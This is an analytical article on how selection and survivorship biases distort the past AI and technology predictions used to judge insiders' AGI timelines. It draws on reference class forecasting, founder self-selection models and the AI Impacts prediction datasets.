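# Selection and survivorship biases in reference classes of insider technology predictions

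## How past predictions are used to judge new ones, and where selection enters

Insiders are people who build or fund a technology, such as founders, chief executives and lead researchers, and who publicly predict when it will arrive. Outsiders often judge how far to trust an insider's date by how earlier insiders' dates turned out. Their answer depends on which earlier dates they count, and several processes have already narrowed the dates they can choose from.

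Much of the present interest concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at most cognitive work, though definitions vary. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon'*, reported that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, now expects AGI within two to three years. A common reply is that builders of self-driving cars missed their dates and builders of fusion reactors have missed theirs for decades, so AI executives will be late too. Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) applied the same reasoning to AI itself, noting that two years after ChatGPT appeared, technology leaders were again promising great advances in the next few years. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. In August 2026, he wrote that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027.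 The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, treats this as the same prediction with a later date, although the two milestones differ in wording.

Each version of the argument relies on a sample that nobody has described. Cars and fusion are two of many technologies, and people who cite them seldom explain why they picked those two, how many insiders in each field gave dates, or how many of those dates were cautious.

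Published lists have the same problem more visibly. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a website, labels each entry either falsified or open. It has no label for predictions that came true, so every settled prediction on the site is a failure. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) does include successes. In August 2026 it held twelve forecasts, of which five had settled, with one hit and four misses. But its stated policy is to log "the loudest public predictions", which may well be less accurate than quiet ones. Lists of missed deadlines also omit the opposite error, expecting progress to be slower than it turns out to be. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts saying that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, which suggests that some of them had earlier expected slower progress.

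### Reference class forecasting

The everyday argument is a loose form of reference class forecasting, which corrects an estimate by the typical error of past estimates. A reference class is a set of past cases that someone takes to be similar to the present one and whose outcomes serve to judge it. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a class of similar past cases.
2. Measure how far the estimates in that class missed.
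3. Correct the new estimate by the typical miss.

The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who set out a five-step version in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977). Kahneman and Lovallo later argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Forecasters who do this take an "inside view", building their estimates from plans and scenarios for the case at hand. The alternative is an "outside view". Some writers would now drop that term because it has picked up several other meanings, according to the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*.

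In the best-known example, Kahneman assembled a team in the 1970s to write a curriculum on judgment and decision making for Israeli high schools. After about a year, the members each wrote down how much longer they thought they needed, and their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's curriculum expert, how similar teams had fared from the same stage. Fox replied that about 40 percent had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

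In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman describes Fox's answer as an informal survey that falls below scientific standards of evidence, and he calls its close match with the outcome a fluke. In his account, the general case for the method holds only if the forecaster has chosen the reference class properly. Fox's answer was useful partly because he remembered the teams that gave up. If he had considered only curricula that existed, his reference class would have included only teams that finished.

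A convenient measure of error for technology dates is the delay ratio, which is the time a technology took to arrive divided by the time an insider predicted it would take. If the typical ratio in a reference class is 2, a new insider prediction of three years is adjusted to six. One of the oldest entries in the Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions is from 1958, when the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, so the delay ratio is 3.9.

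The reason for using a ratio goes back to Kahneman and Tversky, who observed that development projects in different technologies look too unlike each other to compare by cost, but become comparable when the forecaster asks by what percentage each went over budget. Overruns reflect how realistic the planners were, and that can be compared across very different projects. The ratio of actual to promised time makes dates comparable in the same way. However, a two-year slip gives a ratio of 3 on a one-year promise and only 1.2 on a ten-year promise, so a class full of short promises will look worse. For an open prediction, one about a technology that has not yet arrived, we know only the minimum ratio. Marcus judged Musk's April 2024 prediction unfulfilled in September 2026, when about 29 months had passed on a promise of about 21, so on his verdict the ratio was at least 1.4.

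Kahneman and Tversky did not simply replace the new estimate with the class average. They let the forecaster keep part of his own view of the case, in proportion to how well such views have predicted outcomes before:

corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (own estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between past predictions and outcomes, 0 if predictions were worthless and 1 if they tracked outcomes perfectly. Suppose the class average is a delay ratio of 2, the forecaster believes this insider will be on time (a ratio of 1), and ρ is 0.6. The corrected ratio is 2 + 0.6 × (1 − 2) = 1.4, so a prediction of three years becomes 4.2 years. But suppose the class average was 2 only because punctual cases were missing, and the true figure is 1.2. The corrected ratio is then 1.08, and three years becomes a little over 3.2. The forecaster can't tell from the calculation whether punctual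 cases are missing from his class. The estimate of ρ can be biased in the same way, since it also comes from remembered or recorded cases.

*Reference Class Selection in Similarity-Based Forecasting of Sales Growth* (2021) points out that Kahneman and Tversky, who founded the method, left no guideline for choosing the class beyond the general rule to use similar cases. They did note that a broad class gives a more reliable average but mixes cases that may have little in common, while a narrow one may be too small to include the eventual outcome. They also considered some questions "essentially unique", with hardly any relevant past cases, such as the date of an effective cure for leukemia.

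The method works best where someone has kept full records. It was first used in practice in 2004, on a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. The promoters estimated £255 million plus a 25 percent allowance for contingency and optimism. Reviewers compared this with the overruns of 46 rail projects and concluded that £357 million was more likely, with an even chance of exceeding it. Cutting that chance to 20 percent would require a budget of £400 million. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009), Flyvbjerg and the Danish consultancy Cowi had drawn this reference class from a database of large projects before the review, working with experts at the UK Department for Transport and using statistical tests to decide whether the projects were comparable. Rail projects suit this method because each has a written budget and eventually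 a final cost, though a correction learned from approved and finished projects has problems of its own. *Report for the Commission of Inquiry Respecting the Muskrat Falls Project* (2019), written for an inquiry into a Canadian hydroelectric scheme, gives 20 to 30 past projects as a typical minimum, whereas AI Forecast Ledger had five settled forecasts.

Forecasting from even a good reference class assumes that the new project will do no better or worse than similar past ones, as *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) states openly. A forecaster may adjust for special circumstances, but only on strong evidence, because the adjustment can reintroduce the optimism that the method is meant to remove. An AI executive who says that this technology is different is asking for such an adjustment. An outsider who refuses it still has to show that the class was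 a suitable starting point.

### Selection bias and survivorship bias

Selection bias occurs when a case's chance of entering the sample depends on what one is trying to measure. The standard example is the *Literary Digest* poll of the 1936 American presidential election. The weekly magazine mailed about 10 million postcard ballots and got nearly 2.4 million back, from which it predicted 54 percent of the vote for Alf Landon and 41 percent for Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won with 61 percent.

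*"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll* (Lusinchi, 2012) found that the poll failed mainly because of who replied, since most of Roosevelt's supporters did not send in their ballots. Textbooks usually blame the mailing list, which came mostly from telephone directories and car registers and so favored the well-off. But a Gallup poll of May 1937, which asked people how they had voted and whether they had returned a *Digest* ballot, showed that owners of telephones and cars had backed Roosevelt. Technology predictions can be skewed in the same way, because even with a complete directory of insiders, the dates would come only from those who chose to give one.

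Survivorship bias is selection bias in which we see only the cases that lasted or succeeded. The usual example is a story about bombers in the Second World War. In the story, returning planes had many hits on the fuselage and few around the engines, so the military wanted to armor the fuselage, but the statistician Abraham Wald objected that planes hit in the engines had not come back. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the dramatic parts of this story. Wald's surviving memoranda contain the statistical problem and a way to approach it, but no advice on armor.

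In one of Wald's worked examples, 400 planes set out and 380 returned, 60 of them with hits. The data on hits covered only the planes that returned. Wald assumed that enemy fire had brought down all 20 missing planes. If each hit was also equally dangerous, a plane had about an 85 percent chance of surviving any one hit. He could calculate this because he knew how many planes had taken off. Nobody has an equivalent count for technology predictions. It would have to come from a sampling frame, which is a complete list of people and statements fixed without regard to how things turned out.

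The direction of the bias depends on which cases people remember. Flyvbjerg and colleagues warn planners that the similar projects they recall most easily are typically successes, so a reference class assembled from memory will be too optimistic. People arguing about AI dates often think first of notorious failures, which would make their reference class too pessimistic.

### Honest error, incentives and selection

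An insider's predicted date may look wrong because the insider made an honest mistake, because he had an incentive to exaggerate, or because the person judging the prediction is looking at a selected set of cases. The data are often not enough to distinguish selection from the other two explanations.

Honest mistakes arise because a plan finishes on time only if nothing goes wrong, and people underestimate the chance that something will. With ten independent risks of 10 percent each, the chance that at least one occurs is about 65 percent. Kahneman and Tversky noted that such underestimates persist even when forecasters are penalized for them.

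Incentives also favor predicting early dates. Fortune (2025) observed that AI leaders' early dates help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars being spent on computing hardware. Researchers have long disagreed about how much weight to give incentives. In 2003, Lovallo and Kahneman explained executives' forecasts mainly by optimism. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, replied in a comment, *Delusions of Success*, that they had underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started.

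Comparing forecasts made under different incentives can sometimes distinguish honest error from exaggeration. Rail projects usually compete for discretionary grants, while road projects mostly do not. Flyvbjerg and colleagues cite a study of 234 rail and road projects in which deliberately slanted forecasts were a stated main cause of inaccuracy in 25 percent of the rail projects and in none of the road projects. The comparison works because the investigators knew the incentives and had a broad set of both kinds of project.

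Selection is harder to detect because it can produce the same pattern as the other two. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, argues that if poor data and models caused the errors in transport forecasts, the errors would average out near zero and shrink over the decades. Neither happens, so he concludes that the forecasts are biased. This reasoning is strong for a broad database of projects, but it fails for a list of famous predictions, because choosing predictions that ran late also moves the average error away from zero.

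In an invented example, ninety insiders each promise a technology in ten years. Thirty technologies arrive after five years, thirty after ten and thirty after twenty. The median delay ratio is 1, so the insiders as a group tend to be neither early nor late. But a writer who collects only broken promises will find thirty cases, all with a ratio of 2. The list would also contain only ratios of 2 if every insider were sincerely too optimistic by a factor of two, or if every insider privately expected twenty years and said ten. Doubling the next insider's forecast would be right in either of those cases, but it would be a mistake in this example.

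### The filters between a belief and a list of cases

A person's private belief about a date must pass through six filters before it appears in an outsider's list of past predictions. The table lists the filters in order, with the effect one would expect from how each one works. "Too early" means insiders appear to promise technologies sooner than they arrive.

| Filter | What gets through more easily | How insiders tend to look |
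|---|---|---|
| Becoming an insider | People who think the technology is near, since they have more reason to found, fund or join a company building it | Too early |
| Speaking | Near dates, which attract money and staff; an insider with doubts can say nothing | Too early |
| Being recorded | Bold statements with a year in them, ahead of hedged ones | Mostly too early |
| Being remembered | Spectacular errors of both kinds, and the early calls of people who later succeeded | Either |
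| Being scored | Whatever the scorer's rules admit, especially for vague, repeated and open predictions | Either |
| Being chosen as an analogy | Technologies that suit the speaker's case | Either |

The predictions people remember can make insiders look either too early or too late. A missed deadline makes a good anecdote, but so does a failed reverse prediction, a statement that something will not happen by a given date. A collection of remarks like "never in our lifetime", each followed by success, makes insiders look too late. Scoring can also bias the result in either direction. Dropping every open prediction because it has no final delay ratio removes the longest delays from the class and makes insiders look better than they are. Counting each repetition of a missed date as a new failure makes them look worse. A plain verdict of "missed" also hides the size of the error, so a date missed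 by three months counts the same as one missed by thirty years. When choosing analogies, a skeptic can cite fusion, and an enthusiast can cite a technology that arrived ahead of its promised date.

Weak filters combine into a stronger one when they favor the same predictions. If a prediction with a near date is one and a half times as likely as one with a distant date to pass each of three filters, it is about 3.4 times as likely to pass all three. Filters that favor opposite kinds of predictions can cancel out, so a list that shows no lean toward near or distant dates may still be heavily selected.

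Today's predictions have been through only some of the filters that past ones have. Hassabis became an insider, gave a date, and had a journalist write it down. Insiders in earlier technologies went through those filters too, so the correction should include any tendency to predict too early that comes from them, provided the filters were about as strong then as they are now. The later filters are whether a prediction is remembered, how it is scored, and which technologies are chosen as analogies, and they have so far acted mainly on the older cases. If a delay ratio owes its size to those later filters, it reflects the choices of the people who compiled the list, and multiplying Hassabis's two to three years by it would carry those choices into his forecast.

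## How optimists select themselves into founding companies

People who think a technology is near are more likely to start or join a company that builds it. Insiders as a group may therefore expect early dates, even if none of them exaggerates and people in general judge dates well.

*Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) gives an economic model of this effect. The people in the model are rational but start from different beliefs, and each picks the action he thinks most likely to succeed. People are more likely to pick an action if they overestimate its chances, so the actions they pick are disproportionately ones they overrate. This can happen even if a person's errors average zero across all the options he considered.

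### A worked example

Suppose a technology will arrive in 20 years. Many people could start a company to build it, and each has an estimate of when it will arrive. The estimates follow a normal distribution centered on 20 years with a standard deviation of 5, so about two thirds of them lie between 15 and 25 years. Suppose also that only people who expect the technology within 15 years start companies.

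The cut-off is one standard deviation below the center, so about 16 percent of people become founders. Their average estimate is

20 − 5 × φ(1) / Φ(−1) = 20 − 5 × 0.242 / 0.159 ≈ 12.4 years

Here φ(1) is the height of the standard normal curve one standard deviation from its center, and Φ(−1) is the share of the area under the curve that is more than one standard deviation below the center. On average, the founders promise the technology in 12.4 years, but it takes 20, a delay ratio of about 1.6. Every founder's forecast is at least five years too early, although the whole crowd is right on average. The people who stayed out expect the technology in 21.4 years on average, which is slightly too late.

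The size of the error depends on how much people disagree and on how near the technology must seem before someone founds a company.

| Standard deviation of estimates | Founds a company if expecting arrival within | Share who become founders | Founders' average estimate | 20 years divided by that estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 years | 15 years | 2% | 14.1 years | 1.42 |
| 5 years | 15 years | 16% | 12.4 years | 1.62 |
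| 7.5 years | 15 years | 25% | 10.5 years | 1.90 |
| 5 years | 20 years | 50% | 16.0 years | 1.25 |
| 5 years | 10 years | 2% | 8.1 years | 2.46 |

The founders' error grows as people disagree more, and people tend to disagree widely about technologies nobody has built yet. But real founders also weigh money, skill and temperament, so a sharp cut-off exaggerates the effect. If the expected date only partly determines who enters, the founders' average moves back toward 20 years.

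Experiments suggest that people do not allow for this effect in their own choices. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment*, by Jordan Tong, Daniel Feiler and Anastasia Ivantsova, reports four studies with students and managers. In one experiment, described in Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, participants looked at listing sheets for recently sold houses, picked the one they thought had sold for the most, and estimated its price. They overestimated the price significantly, compared with their estimates for single houses assigned at random. In a later experiment, participants overestimated the houses they would choose even before choosing them, so a wish to justify the choice afterward can't explain that result.

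The overestimates grew when the options were close in value, when their values were more uncertain, and when there were more of them. The effect of having more options follows from simple statistics, and decision analysts call a version of it the optimizer's curse. If all the options are equally good and the estimates are unbiased, the highest of two estimates is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high, the highest of five 1.16, and the highest of ten 1.54. An engineer who compares ten technologies and goes to work on the one that looks nearest has probably misjudged its date by more than an engineer who compared two.

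Feiler still advises people to pick the option that looks best, but to lower their expectations of it. By the same reasoning, a founder can be right to start a company even if they are wrong about when its product will arrive.

### Optimism before and after starting a business

Cassar, in *Are Individuals Entering Self-Employment Overly Optimistic?*, found similar optimism among people setting up businesses, who substantially overestimated the chance that their efforts would lead to one. But the work of setting up a business may itself make people optimistic. To show that optimists are more likely to start businesses, researchers have to measure people's optimism before they begin.

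Dawson, de Meza and colleagues (2014), in *Entrepreneurship*, measured people's optimism before, during and after self-employment using the British Household Panel Survey, which began in 1991 with about 5,000 households. Every year, interviewers asked household members whether they expected to be financially better off, worse off or about the same in a year's time, and a year later asked how things had turned out. Employees who would later become self-employed were about 10 percent more likely to predict an improvement than employees who never did, after allowing for their actual prospects. Once people were self-employed, the difference was about 38 percent. Those who had returned to paid jobs were about as optimistic as employees who would later become self-employed.

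It seems that optimism drew people into self-employment, which then made them more optimistic. A researcher who surveyed only people already in business would have seen the 38 percent difference and might have attributed all of it to their disposition.

Future entrants can look like optimists even if their forecasts were reasonable. Suppose half of all employees will turn out to earn 100 and half 50, and nobody knows in advance which kind he is. Everyone sensibly forecasts 75. The low earners then leave for self-employment, where they can expect 60. A researcher looking back finds that the people who left had forecast too much. Dawson and colleagues checked for this and found that it could not be the whole explanation, because the future self-employed had higher expectations than other employees as well as worse results. Employees who said they would like to start a business in the next year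 were also more optimistic than those who did not. They stated this wish at the time of the forecast, so later disappointments could not have affected which group they were in.

Optimists might still start businesses because they have spotted better opportunities, in which case they should do well. De Meza, Dawson and colleagues (2019) tested this with the same survey in *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, following 618 employees who later became self-employed business owners and 7,367 who did not. They scored each person's optimism by the gap between forecasts and outcomes during paid employment, leaving out the year before any switch, and compared the scores with later earnings, controlling for past earnings. Self-employed people with below-average optimism earned 32 percent more than those with above-average optimism. Among people who stayed employees, the more optimistic earned slightly more.

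De Meza and colleagues attribute the result to who chooses to start a business. Realists leave their jobs only for businesses that will probably pay better, while optimists also leave for weaker ones that they overrate, so the optimists who start businesses earn less on average. Earnings fell steadily as optimism rose, which fits this explanation better than the alternative that optimism makes people run their businesses badly. Under that alternative, realists should have earned more than both pessimists and optimists. The researchers accept that some unmeasured trait could explain the pattern, though they could not think of a likely one.

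The studies covered ordinary business owners forecasting their own finances a year ahead, so they support the direction of the bias in technology dates but provide little evidence of its size. They also suggest that general optimism has only a weak effect on who starts a business. The future self-employed scored only 0.115 standard deviations above average on optimism. If founders' dates in the worked example were earlier than average by the same fraction of a standard deviation, they would be about seven months too early, compared with 7.6 years under the sharp cut-off. The optimism score is a noisy measure, so the real difference is probably larger. Even so, a bias of many years would require people to become founders partly because of their view of the particular technology, not just their general optimism. That is plausible for a company founded to build AGI, since someone who thinks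 AGI is a century away would have little reason to start one, but less plausible for a company that can sell useful AI products in the meantime.

### Comparisons among AI researchers

In *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, the research project AI Impacts looked for this kind of selection among people who predict AI, using public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades sooner than the median AI researcher outside AGI. People outside AI expected it several decades later still.

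These figures are old and come from small samples. The statements made since 2000 include 13 from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, 6 from futurists and 6 from others. The median also hides much of the variation. As of 2015, AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* put the gap between AGI researchers and other AI researchers at about five years among the most optimistic members of each group, and at sixty years or more among the least optimistic.

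AI Impacts treats the gaps as a rough upper limit on the selection bias, because wishful thinking and other errors could also contribute to them. Part of each gap should also come from excessive pessimism in the group the optimists left, but that part should be small when that group is much larger than the one they joined. In the worked example, the founders' error accounts for 7.6 years of the roughly nine-year gap between founders and everyone else, and everyone else's error accounts for the other 1.4.

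The page warns that expertise is hard to rule out as an explanation. AGI researchers may have expected early dates because they understood something that others did not. The futurists in the dataset are weak evidence against this, since they were about as optimistic as the AGI researchers and presumably had less technical knowledge, but six recent statements are too few to settle the question. AI Impacts also notes in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that people who make public predictions expect earlier dates than people surveyed more randomly, so the gaps may partly reflect who chose to speak.

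More recent comparisons include the leaders of AI companies. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, lists the year by which each of five groups saw a 25 percent chance of AGI.

| Group | When they answered | 25 percent chance of AGI by |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies | January 2025 | 2026 |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | January 2025 | 2027 |
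| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 2023 | about 2029 |
| Published AI researchers | 2023 | about 2032 |
| Superforecasters, chosen for accuracy on political questions | 2022 | 2047 |

Company leaders' dates were thus about six years earlier than published researchers', but this gap is a poor measure of selection. The researchers were asked about AI that could do every task better or more cheaply than humans, while the leaders' definition was unclear. The answers also came more than a year apart, while every group was moving its dates earlier. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the researchers' median date for AI that could do every task became 13 years earlier.

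The Metaculus users are the most useful comparison because they answered in the same month as the company leaders and their forecasts were only a year later. Most of them presumably do not run AI companies. 80,000 Hours suspects that they and the Samotsvety forecasters are also unusually interested in AI. Early forecasts may therefore be linked more to interest in AI than to working in it. That fits the optimism explanation, but people who follow a field closely also know more about it, which could also explain their early forecasts.

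### Do insiders know more?

A comment on the EA Forum post *four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* objects to relying on surveys of OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers. The commenter compares this to citing philosophers of religion, most of whom are theists, as evidence that most philosophers are theists. This is a fair warning against treating laboratory staff as typical of AI researchers, but it does not show that laboratory staff are wrong. People may join a field because of their beliefs, or form those beliefs because of what they learn there.

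80,000 Hours argues against discounting company leaders entirely. It accepts that they are selected for enthusiasm about AI and have reasons to promote their own work. But they see the next generation of systems before anyone else, and they have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even though they were too optimistic. It concludes that progress will probably be slower than they expect, but perhaps only by a few years.

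The record of AI researchers in general supports part of this argument. In 2022, they did not expect AI to write simple Python code until around 2027. By 2023 they had moved this to 2025, and AI could certainly do it by 2024. The wider field's forecasts are therefore not a neutral standard for measuring insiders' optimism. Grace and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), which reports the 2023 survey, cautions that its respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting AI progress.

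The worked example assumed that the crowd was right on average. If the technology instead arrives in 12 years and everyone's estimates stay as they were, the same people start companies and make the same predictions, but the founders are almost exactly right on average and the crowd's average estimate is eight years too late. The gap between the two groups is the same in both cases, so an outsider can't tell from the gap alone which group is wrong.

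Both explanations may also be partly true. Suppose each founder is working on a different design, and half the variance in people's estimates reflects real differences in how long the designs will take. Founders who promise their products in 12.4 years on average will deliver them in about 16.2, a delay ratio of 1.3 instead of 1.6.

Access to unreleased systems probably helps most with short forecasts. A laboratory that has tested its next model knows what the public will see some months later, but it learns much less from this about obstacles ten years away. The leaders' recent accuracy is also weaker evidence than it looks, because people who always expect fast progress will do well when progress is fast.

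Several kinds of data would help to separate knowledge from optimism.

| What to compare | If insiders know more | If insiders are mainly optimists |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on the same short-term questions, answered on the same day | Insiders' errors are smaller | Insiders' errors are mostly in the early direction |
| Outsiders' dates after laboratories release what they had seen privately | Outsiders move toward the insiders' earlier dates | The gap remains |
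| Dates that people gave before joining | Future insiders resemble their peers, and a gap opens after they join | Future insiders already expect early dates |
| Dates from staff who joined for unrelated reasons, such as a laboratory buying their employer | As early as other insiders' dates | Later than other insiders' dates |

No single comparison is decisive. A gap that opens after people join could come from private information or from the working environment, which seems to have caused it among the British self-employed. Someone who expected early dates before joining may already have known more than their peers. Scored short-term forecasts are the best evidence because they show whether insiders are more accurate than outsiders.

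The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is collecting some of this evidence. It surveys AI scientists, industry leaders and others every month, and also questions superforecasters and the general public. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* describes questions about AGI and about near-term progress on a benchmark for the length of tasks that AI can complete. The panel has also begun repeating questions from its first wave in the summer of 2025, so researchers can see which groups change their minds and in which direction. Testing whether optimists are more likely to join laboratories would instead require a panel that recruited students and followed them into their careers.

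### Correcting for entry only once

If earlier insiders selected themselves the same way AI executives do, their delay ratios already include the resulting bias. In the worked example, founders' dates have a delay ratio of about 1.6. If the founder of a similar company now promises a product in ten years, the corrected estimate is about 16 years. An outsider who then multiplies by 1.6 again because founders are optimists counts the same bias twice and gets about 26 years.

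The reviewers of the Edinburgh tram avoided this mistake by replacing the promoters' 25 percent allowance with the correction from past rail projects. Applying the correction on top of the allowance would have given an estimate of about £446 million instead of £357 million.

A separate correction for entry is reasonable when the past cases come from people who selected themselves less strongly. A reference class of forecasts by academics, government planners, or founders who entered more readily would probably understate the error of today's founders. If earlier founders started companies whenever they expected the technology within 20 years, their ratio in the worked example would be 1.25. If today's founders start companies only when they expect it within 15 years, their ratio would be 1.62, and the right additional factor would be about 1.3 (1.62/1.25).

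People who founded AGI companies when few others took the idea seriously probably held views far from the average, which implies a strict cut-off and a large bias. People who join a large AI company today may do so for the salary and need not have any view about AGI, so the correction should probably be larger for an early founder than for a recently hired executive. However, nobody has measured how strong self-selection was in either group.

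The bias is also better carried over as a ratio than as a fixed number of years, provided that disagreement about the date shrinks in proportion to the time remaining. AI Impacts found a gap of two decades when many researchers thought human-level AI was decades away, and adding twenty years to Hassabis's prediction of two to three would make no sense. If we divide every number in the worked example by five, the technology arrives in four years and founders expect it in about two and a half. The error falls from 7.6 years to 1.5, while the delay ratio stays at 1.6.

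Founders who started a company because of an early date may also have seen years of contrary evidence since, which should reduce their original bias. But people in Van den Steen's model tend to blame failures on outside causes and credit successes to their own choices, which would slow the learning. The British self-employed also became more optimistic after entry. For an executive who has spent many years in AI, the safest comparison is with dates that earlier founders gave at a similar stage, rather than when they were starting out.

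## Which predictions are stated and recorded

An insider's predicted date enters a reference class only if the insider announces it and a collector records it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* argues that both steps favor early dates.

People tend to state beliefs that they think others do not already hold. AI Impacts points out that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", which probably does not reflect what most people believe. Writers about the future want to surprise their readers, so someone with an ordinary view of when AI will arrive has little reason to write a book about it. This effect alone would favor very late dates as well as very early ones.

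Predictions of early dates are more likely to be stated and recorded. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years will worry and talk about it more than someone who expects it in a hundred, and publishers probably prefer more alarming books.

### Reverse predictions

Early dates also dominate when the record omits predictions that a technology will not arrive by a given year. The inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, by 2029. Kapor bet that none would. A collection of AI predictions compiled for MIRI included Kurzweil's side of the bet but left out Kapor's, although both men had committed to the same year.

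The collection also contained several estimates of exactly 70 years, from a group of people who had apparently been choosing between "within 70 years", "much later" and "never". Whoever coded the answers recorded "within 70 years" as a prediction of 70 years and left out the other answers. If 30 people out of 100 chose "within 70 years", the collection would contain 30 predictions of 70 years and no record that the rest of the group expected AI much later or never. It would also misstate the views of the 30, some of whom may have expected AI in 20 years.

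Careful coding can't recover a prediction that nobody stated. AI Impacts imagines ten people who each write a book about the year 2050 and each expect AI in a different decade of this century. Those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, but the others will describe 2050 without AI, so a collector will find no prediction to record in their books. If their dates are 2005, 2015 and so on up to 2095, the median of all ten is 2050, but the median of the five recorded dates is 2025. If the books were written in 2000, the median wait would appear to be 25 years instead of 50.

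AI Impacts has since recoded the collection to keep both kinds of statement. In its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a statement can have a "minimum probable year", the earliest year by which the speaker considers AI more likely than not, and a "maximum improbable year", the latest year by which the speaker considers it less likely than not. Kurzweil's side of the bet has only a minimum probable year and Kapor's has only a maximum improbable year, both 2029. The statement "AI will arrive in about 2045" has both. The median minimum probable year is 2037, and the median maximum improbable year is 2033.

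A reverse prediction gives only a lower limit on the speaker's date, since someone who denies that AI will exist in 2050 may also doubt that it will exist in 2065. It can turn out right or wrong, but it gives no predicted date, so it has no delay ratio. An outsider who builds a reference class entirely from delay ratios therefore excludes reverse predictions, even if the collector kept them.

### The collection behind many claims about AI predictions

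Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature for the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) analyzed the 95 that gave a date. It put arguments that AI is impossible in a separate category, so the 95 exclude people who expected AI never to arrive.

Stuart Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, or the year to which the speaker gave a 50 percent chance. If someone predicted only partial AI or only superintelligent AI, he used that date unchanged. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he mentions that the list includes his own 2007 prediction of AI in 2207, which he no longer stands by.

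One of the paper's main findings, that experts' predictions looked like those of non-experts, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that the error apparently came from misreading a spreadsheet column. The column showed whether a prediction relied on expert authority, as opposed to a model or an argument, and not whether the person making it was an expert. Kurzweil, the roboticist Rodney Brooks and three others each appeared as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agree that the finding was an error, and MIRI added a warning to the paper in October 2017. The finding is therefore not evidence that insiders know as little as everyone else.

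Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI between 16 and 25 years away, a finding that does not depend on that column. But the 95 included duplicates and repeated predictions by the same people, so they were not 95 separate opinions.

AI Impacts removed duplicates, repeats made within ten years of each other, survey results entered as single predictions, statements about something other than general AI, and some entries with a collection bias it could not correct. It also added a few predictions it knew of, for a total of 65. Under Armstrong's method of interpreting dates, the median stayed at 2030 and the mean rose from 2040 to 2046, though a few extreme dates strongly affect the mean.

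Cleaning the data could not change which sources the collectors had searched. Muehlhauser (2016), who had helped commission the collection, later reviewed it for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker. He assigned 5 forecasts to the earliest AI scientists, 18 to a close group of futurists that emerged in the 1990s, 23 to people whom the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012, and 29 to "other". These counts add up to 75, not 65. He also says the first three groups make up about 70 percent of the forecasts. Their 46 forecasts are 71 percent of 65, so the 29 is probably a misprint for 19.

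The futurists and Kruel's interviewees both had links to the collectors. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the futurists, had co-founded MIRI, and MIRI had created LessWrong, the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser thinks that people from other circles, such as machine learning, might have found a fairly different set of forecasts. He came across several forecasts that qualified for the collection but were missing from it.

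Kruel also prompted his interviewees for dates, asking each for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, twenty people answered in full, and their median years were 2025, 2035 and 2070. Recording only the 10 percent years would have made the group look ten years more optimistic than recording only the 50 percent years.

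Many of the speakers were not insiders, which is a further problem for judging AI executives. Kruel interviewed Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, but also a historian and the mathematician Timothy Gowers.

### Public statements compared with surveys

Surveys should be less biased by people staying silent. Respondents don't need a striking opinion to take part, they usually answer anonymously, and most decide whether to participate before they see the questions. Analysts can also include answers of "later" or "never". In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, for instance, Grace and colleagues counted "never" answers in the 2023 survey by entering them as 100 million years.

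AI Impacts compared the median dates in several surveys with the median dates in public statements that similar people had made, using statements from its cleaned collection. Where a survey mixed two groups, the table gives a range for the statements.

| Survey | Main participants | Median in survey | Median in similar statements | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel's interviews | AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 | 11 years later |
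| Kruel's interviews | AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 | 2 years earlier |
| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2040 | 2033 | 7 years later |
| FHI | AGI researchers and others | 2050 | 2033–2062 | Within range |
| Klein | Futurists and others | 2050 | 2030–2062 | Within range |
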